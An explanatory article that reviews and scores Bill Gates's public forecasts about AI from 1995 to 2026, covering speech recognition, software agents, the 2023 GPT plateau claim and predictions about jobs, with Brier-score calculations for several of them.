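# Bill Gates's AI forecasts, 1995 to 2026

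## Speech recognition and software agents: the forecasts from 1995, and how to score them

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft with Paul Allen in 1975 and was its chief executive until 2000. For more than thirty years he has publicly forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) would do and when, first in a best-selling book in 1995 and later in speeches, interviews and essays. Most of the world's personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows when the book came out. Gates predicted that people would soon talk to their computers, and Microsoft was paying for research to make that possible.

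Gates gave up full-time work at Microsoft in 2008. Gates (2008), in *Press Roundtable*, told reporters that he would keep an office there for about a day a week and spend most of his time on the Gates Foundation. He left Microsoft's board in 2020 but still advises the company and holds its shares. His interest in the company matters when reading the forecasts, because many of them were also product plans. Gates (1997), in *Remarks by Bill Gates*, told an audience of corporate technology buyers that Microsoft was "betting the company" on computers that could listen, talk and read handwriting. A chief executive who has made that bet is unlikely to tell customers that the technology is twenty years away.

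### Putting a number on a forecast

A *resolvable forecast* has a date and an outcome clear enough that people who disagree could agree whether it came true. "More web searches by voice than by keyboard by February 2013" is resolvable, but "Speech will have a big impact" is too vague and has no date. A *hedge* is a phrase, such as "probably" or "I could be wrong", that lowers the confidence of a forecast without giving a number. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecasts come true. If a well-calibrated person calls a hundred things 90% likely, about ninety of them happen. One forecast therefore provides almost no evidence of a person's calibration.

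The usual measure for a single forecast is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. If the real chance of the event is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q) and is smallest when p equals q. On average, then, a forecaster does best by stating the probability he believes, provided the belief is sound.

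Gates rarely gave a probability and often gave no date, so anyone scoring his forecasts has to fill the gaps. The research group Arb had to deal with missing dates when it graded old predictions by the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, most of which had no clear date. According to Cold Takes, Arb generally filled in the average time horizon. The errors this introduces may cancel out over hundreds of forecasts, but with only a handful from Gates, the assumed horizon can determine the result.

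### *The Road Ahead* and the autumn of 1995

Gates published *The Road Ahead* on 24 November 1995, with the Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold and the journalist Peter Rinearson as co-authors. Its main subject was the "information highway", a future network that Gates then saw as grander than the internet. He wrote in the foreword that in ten years what he had got right would seem obvious and what he had got wrong would be "humorous" (quoted in GeekWire, 2025).

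Elon University's database of 1990s predictions about the internet includes Gates's passages on AI, with page numbers. The passage on speech (pages 77 and 78) starts cautiously. Gates expected people to talk to their televisions and computers in a limited vocabulary at first, and the exchanges to become conversational "eventually." Software could already handle set commands such as "Call my sister." Handling an arbitrary sentence was much harder, but Gates wrote without hedging that "in the next 10 years this too will become possible," which makes the forecast due at the end of 2005.

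A few pages later Gates turned to software agents, programs that learn what a user wants and carry out tasks on the user's behalf. Elon University's entry for pages 83 and 84 quotes his definition of an agent as "a filter that has taken on a personality and seems to show initiative." The agent would remember what its user had done, find patterns and make suggestions. Gates called this "softer software", which would appear to get smarter with use, while an ordinary program stays the same once written. He compared it to a new office assistant, who needs some months on the job before being able to follow an instruction to send a memo to everybody who should know about it. Gates gave no date for this forecast, or for the one in another passage recorded by Elon University, where he listed agents, queries, filters and hyperlinks as the main tools for finding information on the highway.

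He was also confident about social interfaces, in which the computer presents itself as a character with a personality. He expected "lots of them in the future", as quoted by Elon University. He conceded on pages 85 and 86 that some people found the idea creepy, but he believed even they would like it once they had tried it.

In the foreword, Gates complained that the public misunderstood the highway. Some people thought it was just the existing internet or 500 television channels, he wrote, while others hoped or feared that it would produce machines as intelligent as humans. He answered, "Those developments will come, but they are not the highway" (page XII, according to Elon University). This is a weaker forecast than it sounds, because "those developments" also includes the television channels and Gates gave no date for any of them.

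Gates sounded much less sure three days after publication, when David Letterman asked him on his late-night television show what the next level of computing might be. Letterman's *Bill Gates Explains the Internet to Dave (1995)* (2022) gives the broadcast date as 27 November 1995. "Eventually we may figure out how to make the computer think", Gates answered, according to Benzinga's *Bill Gates Once Warned That Computers Might Eventually Think On Their Own*. The podcaster Ezra Klein played the clip back to Gates three decades later, and *Просто безумие* (2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times transcript, gives the rest of the answer. Gates told Letterman that there had been practically no progress, that nobody knew when it would happen, and that some people thought it never would. When Letterman suggested that nobody really wanted computers to think, Gates agreed that the thought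 was scary, years before he treated it as a practical danger.

In a third version of the book, Gates wrote that programs would eventually recreate some elements of human intelligence, but "I don't think it's likely to happen in my lifetime." GeekWire quotes the line, probably from the 1996 paperback, for which Gates and Rinearson went over every sentence and added 20,000 words. So within about a year Gates had written that machines as smart as people will come, that they may come, and that even some elements of human intelligence probably wouldn't be recreated in his lifetime. Only the last of these forecasts could be proved wrong, and it has been. It is his clearest miss about thinking machines, and it was too pessimistic. Recreating "some elements of human intelligence" is a low bar, and Gates told Klein that by the end of 2025 Anthropic's Claude models could match him at programming, which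 he regards as his strongest skill.

### One speech forecast, two scores

The arbitrary-sentence forecast is the best candidate in the book for a Brier score because it has a date, but it still needs a probability. "Will become possible" is firm language from someone who knew the field, so 90% seems fair.

On a loose reading, deciphering an arbitrary sentence means transcribing sentences outside a fixed list of commands, with mistakes allowed. Software that could do this had to exist by the end of 2005, and it was on sale long before then. Jim Forbes (1997), in *Speak Now, or Hold Your PC*, a report for *Windows Magazine*, already treated dictation programs as an established product that Microsoft wanted to improve on. The outcome is 1, and the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, close to perfect.

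On a strict reading, the computer had to handle ordinary speech on any subject about as well as a person does, and it could not. Harvard Gazette (2004) reported Gates telling students that speech recognition was still imperfect. In *College Tour*, a talk at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2008, Gates (2008) still claimed good quality only for speech in a "known domain", such as a call to directory enquiries. The outcome is therefore 0, and the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

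The same sentence and the same probability thus give 0.01 or 0.81, depending on how the sentence is read. Choosing 70% instead of 90% would still leave the scores far apart, at 0.09 and 0.49. In general, the gap between the readings is p² − (1 − p)², or 2p − 1, so the interpretation matters more the surer the forecaster sounds.

The strict version came true about eleven years late. Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. In October 2016 a Microsoft team reported a rate of 5.9% on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, matching the professional transcribers it tested on the same recordings. That result covers only transcription. If "decipher" meant understanding what the speaker wanted, as the surrounding talk of conversation suggests, the forecast did not come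 true until the chatbots of the 2020s.

### The speech forecast repeated, 1997 to 2008

In a 1987 article, the subject of Smithsonian Magazine's *1987 Predictions From Bill Gates* (2012), Gates had already imagined that in twenty years people would ask a machine aloud for pictures by Leonardo da Vinci. He made forecasts frequently after *The Road Ahead*. Forbes reported that by September 1997 he was predicting that speech would "soon" be the main way to control a PC.

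That October, Gates made two forecasts about speech recognition within a week. On the 1st, according to Schreiber's *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition*, he forecast that within ten years speech recognition and speech output would be good enough to become "a standard part of the interface". On the 6th he told the corporate buyers that they would not recognise the PC of five years later, because "speech will have come into the interface". The two forecasts are consistent if he meant five years for getting speech into Windows and ten for making it work well. In the same session Gates admitted that progress had been disappointing. He said that the demonstrations had been great ten years earlier, but nobody had put together a good system. He gave reasonable grounds for thinking this was about to change, chiefly faster processors and Microsoft's own research, although much the same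 things had not produced a good system over the previous decade.

The five-year version came due in October 2002. Microsoft had added dictation to Office XP the year before, so speech had arrived in a limited sense, but people still used a keyboard and mouse, and anyone from 1997 would have recognised the PC. The ten-year version, due in October 2007, did a little better. Windows Vista, released to the public that January, had a full speech recogniser built in, but hardly anyone noticed. A member of the speech team wrote in Microsoft's *Bill Gates talks about Speech Recognition* that new acquaintances were surprised to hear it existed. The same post includes an interview from October 2007 in which the reporter Ina Fried suggested to Gates that voice had been slow to catch on. "That's fair," he replied. He said voice was harder, and the keyboard worked so well for most people that manufacturers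 were now putting keyboards into phones. Speech had become a standard part of the package but not of how people used it, and "perfected", the word Gates had used in 1997, was wrong on any reading.

He had kept renewing the forecast in between. In 1999, according to MIT News, he expected "big progress" in speech and vision within a decade, a forecast vague enough to be hard to prove wrong. In another interview from the 2000s, reposted in Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*, he said it was hard to pick a date, but he expected speech to go mainstream "somewhere over the next decade" and to become the primary way of entering anything on phones. People do talk to their phones now, but they still enter most things by touch.

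By the end of 2005, Gates's repeated forecasts about speech recognition had become a joke. Matthew Thomas went through Gates's statements since 1997 and reduced them to a list of the years by which speech recognition would be mainstream, which Tilkov (2005) passed on in *See BillG follow the DRY Principle*. The list has eighteen entries, which range from 2001 to 2015 and include one product, Windows XP. Seven of them had expired by the end of 2005. The list is a little unfair, because it applies the single word "mainstream" to claims that Gates worded in different ways. Gates was also not the only prominent person to make such claims. Tsai (2005), in *Bill Gates' Speech Recognition Predictions*, remembered Michael Dertouzos, who ran a laboratory with its own speech research, announcing in about 1997 that the technology was ready for the public and giving almost the same talk again around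 2000. The delay puzzled specialists too. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a review written after Apple's Siri came out, opens with the question of why it took so long.

Gates made the speech forecast that is easiest to score on 21 February 2008, in a talk at Carnegie Mellon. He first teased his fellow computer scientists for having been a little optimistic about speech and missing "by a couple of decades or so". He then told the students that within five years people would search by voice more often than by typing, a forecast he introduced with the words "we'd say". Reporters exaggerated the prediction. The CBS News headline *Microsoft Says Goodbye To Keyboards* is close to the opposite of what the transcript shows, since Gates said outright that he was not predicting the end of the keyboard. *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech*, in the trade magazine Speech Technology, likewise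 had him forecasting that people would discard their keyboards, and mentioned his "shaky track record". The magazine also asked some analysts, who forecast well. Daniel Hong of Datamonitor could not see anyone who had a keyboard and could type choosing to search by voice. His colleague Ri Pierce-Grove expected speech to matter more and more in phone searches while the keyboard stayed.

When the forecast came due in February 2013, people still typed their searches. More than three years later, in May 2016, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai said that 20% of queries in Google's mobile app on American Android phones were made by voice, and voice does best on phones. The forecast was wrong, and at 90% confidence it would score 0.81. If "we'd say" counts as a hedge and lowers the confidence to 70%, it would still score 0.49.

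The following month, Gates predicted that within ten years telephone users would be able to ask aloud for information such as nearby restaurants, according to the account reposted by MS Watch (2008). This came true. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, Amazon's Alexa began answering spoken questions in homes a few years later, and by 2018 asking a phone for a restaurant was ordinary. The forecast deserves only modest credit, though, because Microsoft's own Tellme software, which Gates had described at Carnegie Mellon, already ran on mobile phones and answered spoken enquiries about businesses. He was predicting that a product his company was selling would catch on, but other companies' products did instead.

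### Agents and social interfaces

Gates gave no date for his forecast about agents, so it can reasonably be judged a failure or a success, depending on how long it is allowed. If it gets the ten years he allowed for speech recognition, it was due in 2005 and failed badly, but if it gets thirty, it looks prescient. GeekWire took the second view in 2025, when it listed agents as the biggest example of a prediction so far ahead of its time that it was only then coming true, and pointed to the companies that were giving AI assistants a long-term memory.

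One of Gates's remarks suggests why agents took longer than speech recognition. In *Talking to Bill Gates*, a *Scientific American* interview from after the dot-com crash, Stix asked him whether AI was still a useful idea. Gates called himself an AI optimist and claimed huge progress on what he called peripheral problems, including speech and vision. "True learning", he said, was still in its early stages, and researchers had no general theory of it. But the whole point of softer software was to learn what its user wants, which speech recognition alone could not do. The agent forecast therefore depended on the part of AI that Gates considered least advanced, and he gave no sign in the book that this part would be slow to develop. Fortune (2023) reported that he returned to the forecast in November 2023, this time with a deadline of five years.

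Microsoft built social interfaces itself, so they were tested almost at once. Microsoft Bob, launched in March 1995, before the book came out, replaced the usual screen with a cartoon house and talking animal guides. It sold poorly, and Microsoft dropped it within about a year. The company tried again with the Office Assistant in Office 97, an animated helper whose default form was a paperclip that users called Clippy. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and left it out of Office 2007.

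Gates made two claims about social interfaces in 1995. The first, that there would be lots of them, came true almost immediately, if only because Office put one on so many desks. The second and riskier claim was that doubters would warm to them after trying them, but many people who tried Clippy wanted to turn it off. *Bill Gates on why AI agents are better than Clippy*, by Belshaw, reports that Gates later came to see Clippy as merely a bot, not an agent. That technical distinction is fair, but Clippy was still a direct test of his 1995 claim that people would come to like a computer with a personality. Assistants with names and voices have since become popular, but they arrived more than a decade after Clippy and were much more useful.

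### Later verdicts on the book

Gates assessed his own forecasts in November 2020, on the book's twenty-fifth anniversary. He wrote that he had been "too optimistic about some things", while others had happened faster or more dramatically than he imagined (GeekWire, 2020). His example of excess optimism was agents. Thurrott's *Bill Gates Looks Back on "The Road Ahead"* (2020) quotes him more fully. He wrote that working with Siri, Alexa and Microsoft's own Cortana was "still far from the rich experience I had in mind in 1995", and that none of them yet learned about its user as a human assistant does. He qualified his admission with "probably". In the passages that the two outlets quote, Gates discusses individual misjudgements but does not count hits and misses or mention the ten-year deadline for speech.

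Rinearson told GeekWire in 2025 that Gates's vision "has proven to be remarkably accurate, painted broadly". He helped to write the book and later became a Microsoft vice president, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but he volunteered that he and Gates had thought too little about the harm that could follow once anyone could reach an audience of millions. He gave no tally of hits and misses either. In its article, GeekWire treats the misses as exceptions and attributes most of them to misjudging what people would want, with the technology itself turning out largely as described. That explanation fits spoken search and Clippy, but not software that could handle an arbitrary sentence or act as an agent, which plenty of people wanted and nobody could build.

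The programmer Dan Luu, who graded the records of well-known futurists, comes closest to an independent assessment. Luu found "uncanny accuracy on a vision of the future" in Gates, Myhrvold and the old Microsoft leadership, and attributed this to deep knowledge of the field and constant argument among people who had it. Everyone on Luu's independently chosen list had done poorly, so Luu added Gates and a few others from memory as people with decent records, and warned that this could bias the comparison. Luu gave the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who put years on his forecasts, a score of 7%, but gave Gates no percentage because Gates's timeframes were too vague to score.

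## The 2023 forecasts: the "Age of AI" essays and the claim that GPT had reached a plateau

In mid-2022 Gates challenged OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models, to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam without being trained on its specific questions. American high-school students take the exam for college credit, and Gates chose it because it requires critical thinking as well as knowledge of facts. He guessed that the work would take two or three years. His earlier forecasts had rarely included both a clear test and a time estimate. Gates, who had been meeting with the OpenAI team since 2016, describes the challenge in *The Age of AI has Begun*, a March 2023 essay on his blog, Gates Notes.

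OpenAI was ready in September 2022. Its model, an early GPT-4, got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and then answered six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave it a 5, the top mark. The work took about three months, while Gates's estimate was 24 to 36 months, roughly ten times as long. He may have partly underestimated what models could already do. When OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results in March 2023, it also listed a 4 on the same exam for GPT-3.5, the weaker model behind the first ChatGPT, and a 3 usually counts as a pass. Gates published his estimate only after he knew the result, so it can't count for much in scoring his forecasts.

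He had underrated OpenAI before. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recalled Gates's reaction to the company's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in 2019: "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*). The wording is uncertain because Nadella was remembering a six-year-old conversation and began with "I think". That same week, OpenAI restructured and gave Microsoft a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in total. Gates had a technical reason for his doubt. He told Forbes in February 2023 that he had not expected OpenAI's approach to scale without explicit symbolic logic, meaning rules of reasoning that programmers write by hand.

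### The dated claims

Gates put deadlines on more of his claims in 2023 than he had in 1995. The table lists them, including two from an October interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers largely fix invented facts, misread requests and wrong maths | March 2023 | March 2025 | Right on maths, wrong on invented facts |
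| AI revolutionises teaching and learning | March 2023 | 2028 to 2033 | Pending |
| AI works as a teacher's aide and gives feedback on writing | April 2023 | October 2024 | Right, but already happening |
| AI becomes cheaper and reliable enough for medical uses | October 2023 | October 2025 to October 2028 | Right on cost, pending on reliability |
| Researchers fully understand how the models work | October 2023 | October 2033 | Pending |
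| People tell one agent what they want and stop switching between apps | November 2023 | November 2028 | Pending |
| Significant AI use by the general population in rich countries | December 2023 | June to December 2025 | Right, and early |
| A comparable level of use in African countries | December 2023 | About December 2026 | Due now, probably wrong |
| A "massive technology boom" | December 2023 | End of 2029 | Too vague to score |

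In the March essay, Gates also wrote that artificial general intelligence, software able to learn any task or subject, "could be a decade away or a century away", a range so wide that the forecast could hardly be wrong.

His forecast about the models' flaws was much bolder. Gates complained that a model asked for travel advice might recommend hotels that don't exist, and that models got maths problems wrong because they struggled with abstract reasoning. He thought developers would largely fix both flaws in less than two years, "and possibly much faster". They did fix the maths, and in September 2024 OpenAI's o1 model solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. But OpenAI's o3, released a month after Gates's deadline, gave false answers to a third of the questions on the company's own test of facts about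 people, twice the rate of o1. At 80% confidence, the forecast scores 0.04 if judged on maths and 0.64 if judged on invented facts.

Gates has since moved the deadline for reliability, much as he did with speech recognition. In October 2023 he predicted it would take two to five years. In 2024 he called unreliability a "footnote" that would disappear "over a period of years", according to the transcript in Next Big Idea Club's *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think*. In his January 2026 letter, reprinted in Pringle (2026), *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, he concedes that developers of medical AI "still have work to do on reliability".

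### Tutors

In April 2023 Gates told an education conference in San Diego that over the next 18 months AI would "come in as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing", according to Futurism. This had come true by October 2024. A RAND survey found that a quarter of American teachers had used AI for planning or teaching in the 2023–24 school year. But the forecast was a safe one, because Gates had written a month earlier that teachers were already using ChatGPT to comment on students' work.

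He also said that AI would become as good a tutor as any human could be. Futurism put this in "the next few years", while GeekWire, reporting the same talk, wrote "eventually". The words that both quote contain no date. Gates told investors in education technology to expect something like the internet of 1999 to 2001, with far more financial failures than successes in the short run. The earliest date he gave for the revolution in teaching is March 2028. He still put it in the future in January 2026, when he wrote that the AI tutoring he had seen in New Jersey schools would be "game changing" once his foundation had scaled it up.

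### Agents and the end of search sites

*AI is about to completely change how you use computers* repeated the 1995 agent forecast and added a deadline. Gates wrote that software was still "pretty dumb", because people had to choose an app for every task and no app knew much about them. "In the next five years, this will change completely," he wrote. Fortune's report dates the essay to 9 November 2023, so the deadline is November 2028. Gates didn't hedge the forecast. At 90%, it will score 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't. People may well disagree about whether it has come true, because Gates didn't say how many users would have to give up their apps.

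Gates predicted that people who could not write code would create an app by telling an agent what they wanted. This came true early, and by 2026 coding agents could build an app from a description. He also noted that agents had no standard protocol for communicating with each other, and Google published one in April 2025. A harder problem was building the new kind of database he said agents needed, which would store the details of a user's interests and relationships and recall them quickly. In an August 2026 interview with GeekWire, Gates was still describing lasting memory across contexts as a key step to come and speaking of the personal agent in the future tense.

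Gates had made an equally sweeping prediction that spring, at an event for AI investors in San Francisco. He said that once somebody built the winning personal agent, "you'll never go to a search site again", nor to Amazon or a productivity tool (Lev-Ram and Gordon, 2023, *Bill Gates says generative A.I. will free us from ever going to*). He gave no date, but in November he repeated that agents would replace search sites, and the essay's five-year horizon arguably covers the claim. So far AI has changed search sites more than it has replaced them. Google reported more than five trillion searches a year in 2025, and it now puts an AI-written answer above many of the results.

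In May 2023, Gates expected "one company" to create the personal agent and said he would be disappointed if Microsoft were not a contender. By November, he had reversed himself and didn't think any single company would dominate.

### Use in rich countries and in Africa

In his end-of-year letter, *The road ahead reaches a turning point in 2024*, Gates (2023) guessed that ordinary people in high-income countries would reach "significant levels of AI use" within 18 to 24 months. He hedged this forecast with "if I had to make a prediction" and "I would guess". He also gave himself as an example of slow adoption. He had meant to have AI summarise hundreds of pages of briefing papers for his foundation's strategy reviews, but "old habits are hard to break", and he read them as usual.

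"Significant" is vague, but American use passed any sensible threshold. A survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% used generative AI in August 2025, up from about 45% in August 2024. The earlier survey came eight months after the letter, so if anything Gates expected adoption to take too long. At 70% confidence, the forecast scores 0.09.

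He gave African countries "three years or so", or until about now, to reach a comparable level, and they probably haven't. Microsoft's estimates, which run lower than the American survey, put use in the second half of 2025 at about 25% of working-age people in the richer "global North" and 14% in the "global South", with most African countries below that. To catch up, use would have had to roughly double within a year. Gates's weaker claim, that the delay would be much shorter than for earlier inventions, seems more likely to be right.

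### The plateau interview

In his October interview with Handelsblatt, Gates expected less progress than in his other forecasts that year. According to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*, he predicted that GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet built, would not be much better than GPT-4. He also made the broader claim that the current kind of generative AI had reached a ceiling. Gates acknowledged that many good people at OpenAI disagreed, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, and that he could be wrong. Firstpost's headline, *ChatGPT, Generative AI have peaked, OpenAI's GPT-5 won't be much better*, omitted that caveat.

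Gates's standard for a big improvement was the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he called "incredible". This makes his plateau claim somewhat easier to defend, because that jump spanned two model generations and GPT-5 would be only one.

Alongside the plateau claim, Gates predicted that within two to five years developers could cut costs and errors enough to make generative AI usable for drug development and health advice. Costs fell before that period began. OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input for GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023, and $1.25 for GPT-5 in August 2025. But the forecast of fewer errors is hard to reconcile with the narrow claim, because a GPT-5 that made far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 would be much better for most uses.

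### Did GPT-5 prove him right?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Woznicki, in *Bill Gates already said 2 years ago that ChatGPT-5 wouldn't be a*, argued that Gates had predicted this, and that OpenAI had not delivered the revolution it promised, which was supposed to leave every other model far behind.

GPT-5's bad reception is weak evidence for Gates's claim, though. Users compared it with OpenAI's promises and with the models they had used the day before, rather than with GPT-4, which was by then more than two years old. Some of the anger had nothing to do with GPT-5's ability. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, whose manner people liked, and a fault on launch day sent many questions to a weaker version of GPT-5.

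GPT-4 and GPT-5 can be compared directly on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, where guessing scores 25%. On the most carefully checked questions, GPT-4 scored about 39% in 2023 and GPT-5 scored about 86%, so the share of wrong answers fell from about 61% to 14%. OpenAI's o3, released four months before GPT-5, had already scored 83%, which largely explains why GPT-5 felt like a small step.

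The gap in programming was even larger. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in open-source software, GPT-4 fixed fewer than 2% of the problems in 2023. GPT-5 fixed about 75%, though it was tested on a cleaned-up subset and could run code and try again, both of which helped its score. MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, is weak evidence for a plateau because GPT-4 had already scored 86% on it, so later models had little room to improve. Gates's narrow claim was wrong, and it scores 0.49 if his hedge is read as 70% confidence.

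A better defence is that Gates was talking about the existing method of training ever larger models on ever more text. GPT-5 and o3 owed much of their gain to extra training in working through a problem before answering. The closest test of the older method is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, which was a much bigger model without that extra training. It was expensive and impressed few people, so returns from size alone may well have been shrinking, but it still scored 71% on GPQA, far above GPT-4.

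The broad claim has looked less accurate each year. The research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Generative AI could not have improved this much if it had reached its ceiling in October 2023, unless "current generative AI" excludes everything developers have added to it since.

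### How Gates changed his mind

By mid-2024, Gates was already moving away from the claim that GPT had reached a plateau. An interviewer for the Next Big Idea podcast asked him whether models were levelling off, and he answered that there were probably "two more turns of the crank on scaling", from video and from synthetic data (training material that AI produces). He considered metacognition more important, by which he meant the ability to step back from a problem, decide how much effort it deserves, and check the answer. Models of the time produced one token after another without a plan. Gates explained that a model given a hard Sudoku would fill in the top left-hand corner first and so go wrong before it had worked through the rest of the grid.

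This was a good forecast. He expected some progress on metacognition in 2025 and a full solution later. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which could try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Gates also told the Next Big Idea Club that AI "will reach superhuman levels", but gave no date, and admitted that he had not foreseen the leap to GPT-4. He said a few people at OpenAI had believed that scale would carry the models over a threshold, and "I didn't predict that and very few people did."

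By the summer of 2025 he was saying that AI was "improving at a rate that surprises me", in a CNN interview quoted by Fortune (2025). His example was deep research, a feature that searches for sources and summarises them, which he was using a few times a day. Fortune published this on 1 August, six days before GPT-5 came out, so Gates had already given up the plateau claim when people congratulated him on it. In the January 2026 letter he took the opposite position, writing that there was "no upper limit" on how intelligent AI would get and that "the advances will not plateau before exceeding human levels". He put no date on this either, and complained that when people in the field miss their deadlines for human-level AI, the public concludes that it will never come.

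Gates's view changed most on programming. In the same letter he estimated that AI made software developers "at least twice as efficient", which treats it as a tool for programmers. In August 2026 he said that only three technologies had ever truly stunned him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). They were the graphical interface he saw in 1980, OpenAI's demonstration in 2022, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, when he looked at it closely in 2026. He now considered such systems "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at writing code. He told GeekWire that he had not expected "a statistical machine" to learn to read, or to write better code than people do.

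## Jobs: the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In March 2023 Gates expected people to keep the caring professions. He wrote in his "Age of AI" essay that AI would free people to do "things that software never will," such as teaching, caring for patients and supporting the elderly. Less than two years later he predicted that AI would provide the expertise of doctors and teachers for free, and by August 2026 he wanted society to reserve some jobs for people.

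### What Gates said in February 2025

Gates spent that month promoting his memoir, *Source Code*. At Harvard on 3 February he told his audience that "intelligence will be completely free", according to Harvard Magazine's *Bill Gates on AI and Innovation* (2025). He was more careful about medicine, saying that there would "eventually" be no shortage of doctors and that AI would "probably be superior to humans", because some medical decisions call for more knowledge than one person can hold. He gave no date for either.

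On Jimmy Fallon's *Tonight Show*, Gates said that great doctors and great teachers are rare, but that "over the next decade, that will become free, commonplace", referring to medical advice and tutoring (Windows Central, *Bill Gates says AI will replace humans "for most things"*). When Fallon asked whether the world would still need humans, Gates said it wouldn't for "most things". He added, "Well, we'll decide," and gave baseball as an example of something nobody would want to watch computers play (Laptop Mag, *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"*). He said that making things, moving them and growing food would become solved problems "over time".

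Gates made one forecast with a deadline of February 2035 and another with no deadline, and reporters merged them. Huddleston, in *Bill Gates*, a CNBC article from March 2025, wrote that people would no longer be needed for most things "over the next decade". NBC DFW reprinted the article as *Bill Gates*, with a headline that AI would replace "many doctors and teachers" within ten years, and the Australian site The Nightly ran the same article without the word "many". By August 2026 this had become the accepted version. Stanciuc (2026), in *Bill Gates proposes 'Human Reserved' jobs and a tax on AI tokens*, wrote that Gates had spent the previous year predicting that AI would replace doctors and teachers within a decade.

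Free medical advice is a much smaller claim than that. Doctors also examine people, operate on them and take responsibility for their mistakes, and a patient with better advice may well want to see a doctor more often. On a loose reading, the forecast has nearly come true, since anyone with a phone can ask a free chatbot a medical question. It is harder to establish whether the answer is as good as a great doctor's, and Gates wrote in January 2026 that medical AI still needed work on reliability.

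At this stage, he didn't present less work as a threat. He told The Indian Express that "we weren't born to do jobs," according to SlashGear's *You've Been Warned*, and he asked on Fallon's show whether people should work only two or three days a week.

### The "safe jobs" lists

Within weeks, websites were publishing lists of the jobs that Gates supposedly thought AI could not take. Sharma (2025), in *5 Jobs AI Can't Replace According to Bill Gates*, attributed five to the Fallon interview. Lists of three usually include programming, energy and biology, and a list of four also circulates. No known recording or transcript shows Gates giving any such list. The most likely origin is advice he posted for new graduates in May 2017, in which he picked out AI, energy and the biosciences as fields where a young person could have a big impact but did not discuss which jobs would survive.

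The closest Gates came to calling programming a safe job was in early 2025, when he told Axios that computers getting good at coding "doesn't mean humans don't need the skill", according to TweakTown's *Bill Gates weighs in on the AI Revolution*. The remark still falls well short of that, because people can need a skill, such as mental arithmetic, without being paid to use it.

Gates was therefore not reversing himself in August 2026 when he named software engineering among the jobs that AI might affect first. His essay that month, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026), grouped it with sales, customer support and paralegal work. In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint, he wrote that these jobs "may be among the first affected". He expected software to lose fewer jobs on balance than other fields because cheaper programs would create new demand, as long as people remained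 better at some tasks, such as design. The press again made the forecast firmer. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) reported that the same jobs "will be the first to disappear".

### The dated forecasts

| Forecast | Made | Due | Wording | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great medical advice and tutoring become free | February 2025 | February 2035 | No hedge | Free services that match good doctors and tutors |
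| AI's effect on the job market grows | January 2026 | January 2031 | "I think" | Payroll and hiring data |
| Robots begin to compete for some construction and hospitality work | August 2026 | End of the decade | "I think" | Robots doing paid work on sites and in hotels |
| AI hits law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing | August 2026 | August 2036 | No hedge | Employment by occupation |
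| Many jobs disappear for good | August 2026 | None | No hedge | Employment that stays low through a recovery |

In the January forecast, part of his annual letter, Gates wrote that AI was already affecting employment and that he thought the effect would "grow over the next five years" (quoted in Pringle, 2026). Almost any increase would make the forecast true. He also said the transition might take longer than he expected.

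The written forecast about robots is also modest. Some restaurants already use robots to carry dishes, so predicting a robot that "begins to compete" on "some" tasks is hardly bold unless it has to be much more capable than those. Gates limited the forecast to "smart" robots without defining the word. He was bolder when speaking to GeekWire, saying that AI is better at jobs across the whole economy, "including physical jobs when the robots come". He thought that was "only a couple of years" away, or about August 2028.

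The last forecast in the table matters most and is the hardest to score. Gates recalled that American unemployment reached roughly 25% in 1933 and wrote that AI "may not reach this level". He was worried because he doesn't expect jobs lost to AI to come back, whereas jobs returned after the Depression when demand and investment did. He gave no unemployment figure and no year. In an interview with Axios, he offered to stake his reputation that AI "will be very bad for the job market" (*Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, 2026). Scoring that claim would require a definition of "very bad" and a deadline. Assuming the offer means 95% confidence, the Brier score would be 0.0025 if he is right and about 0.90 if he is wrong.

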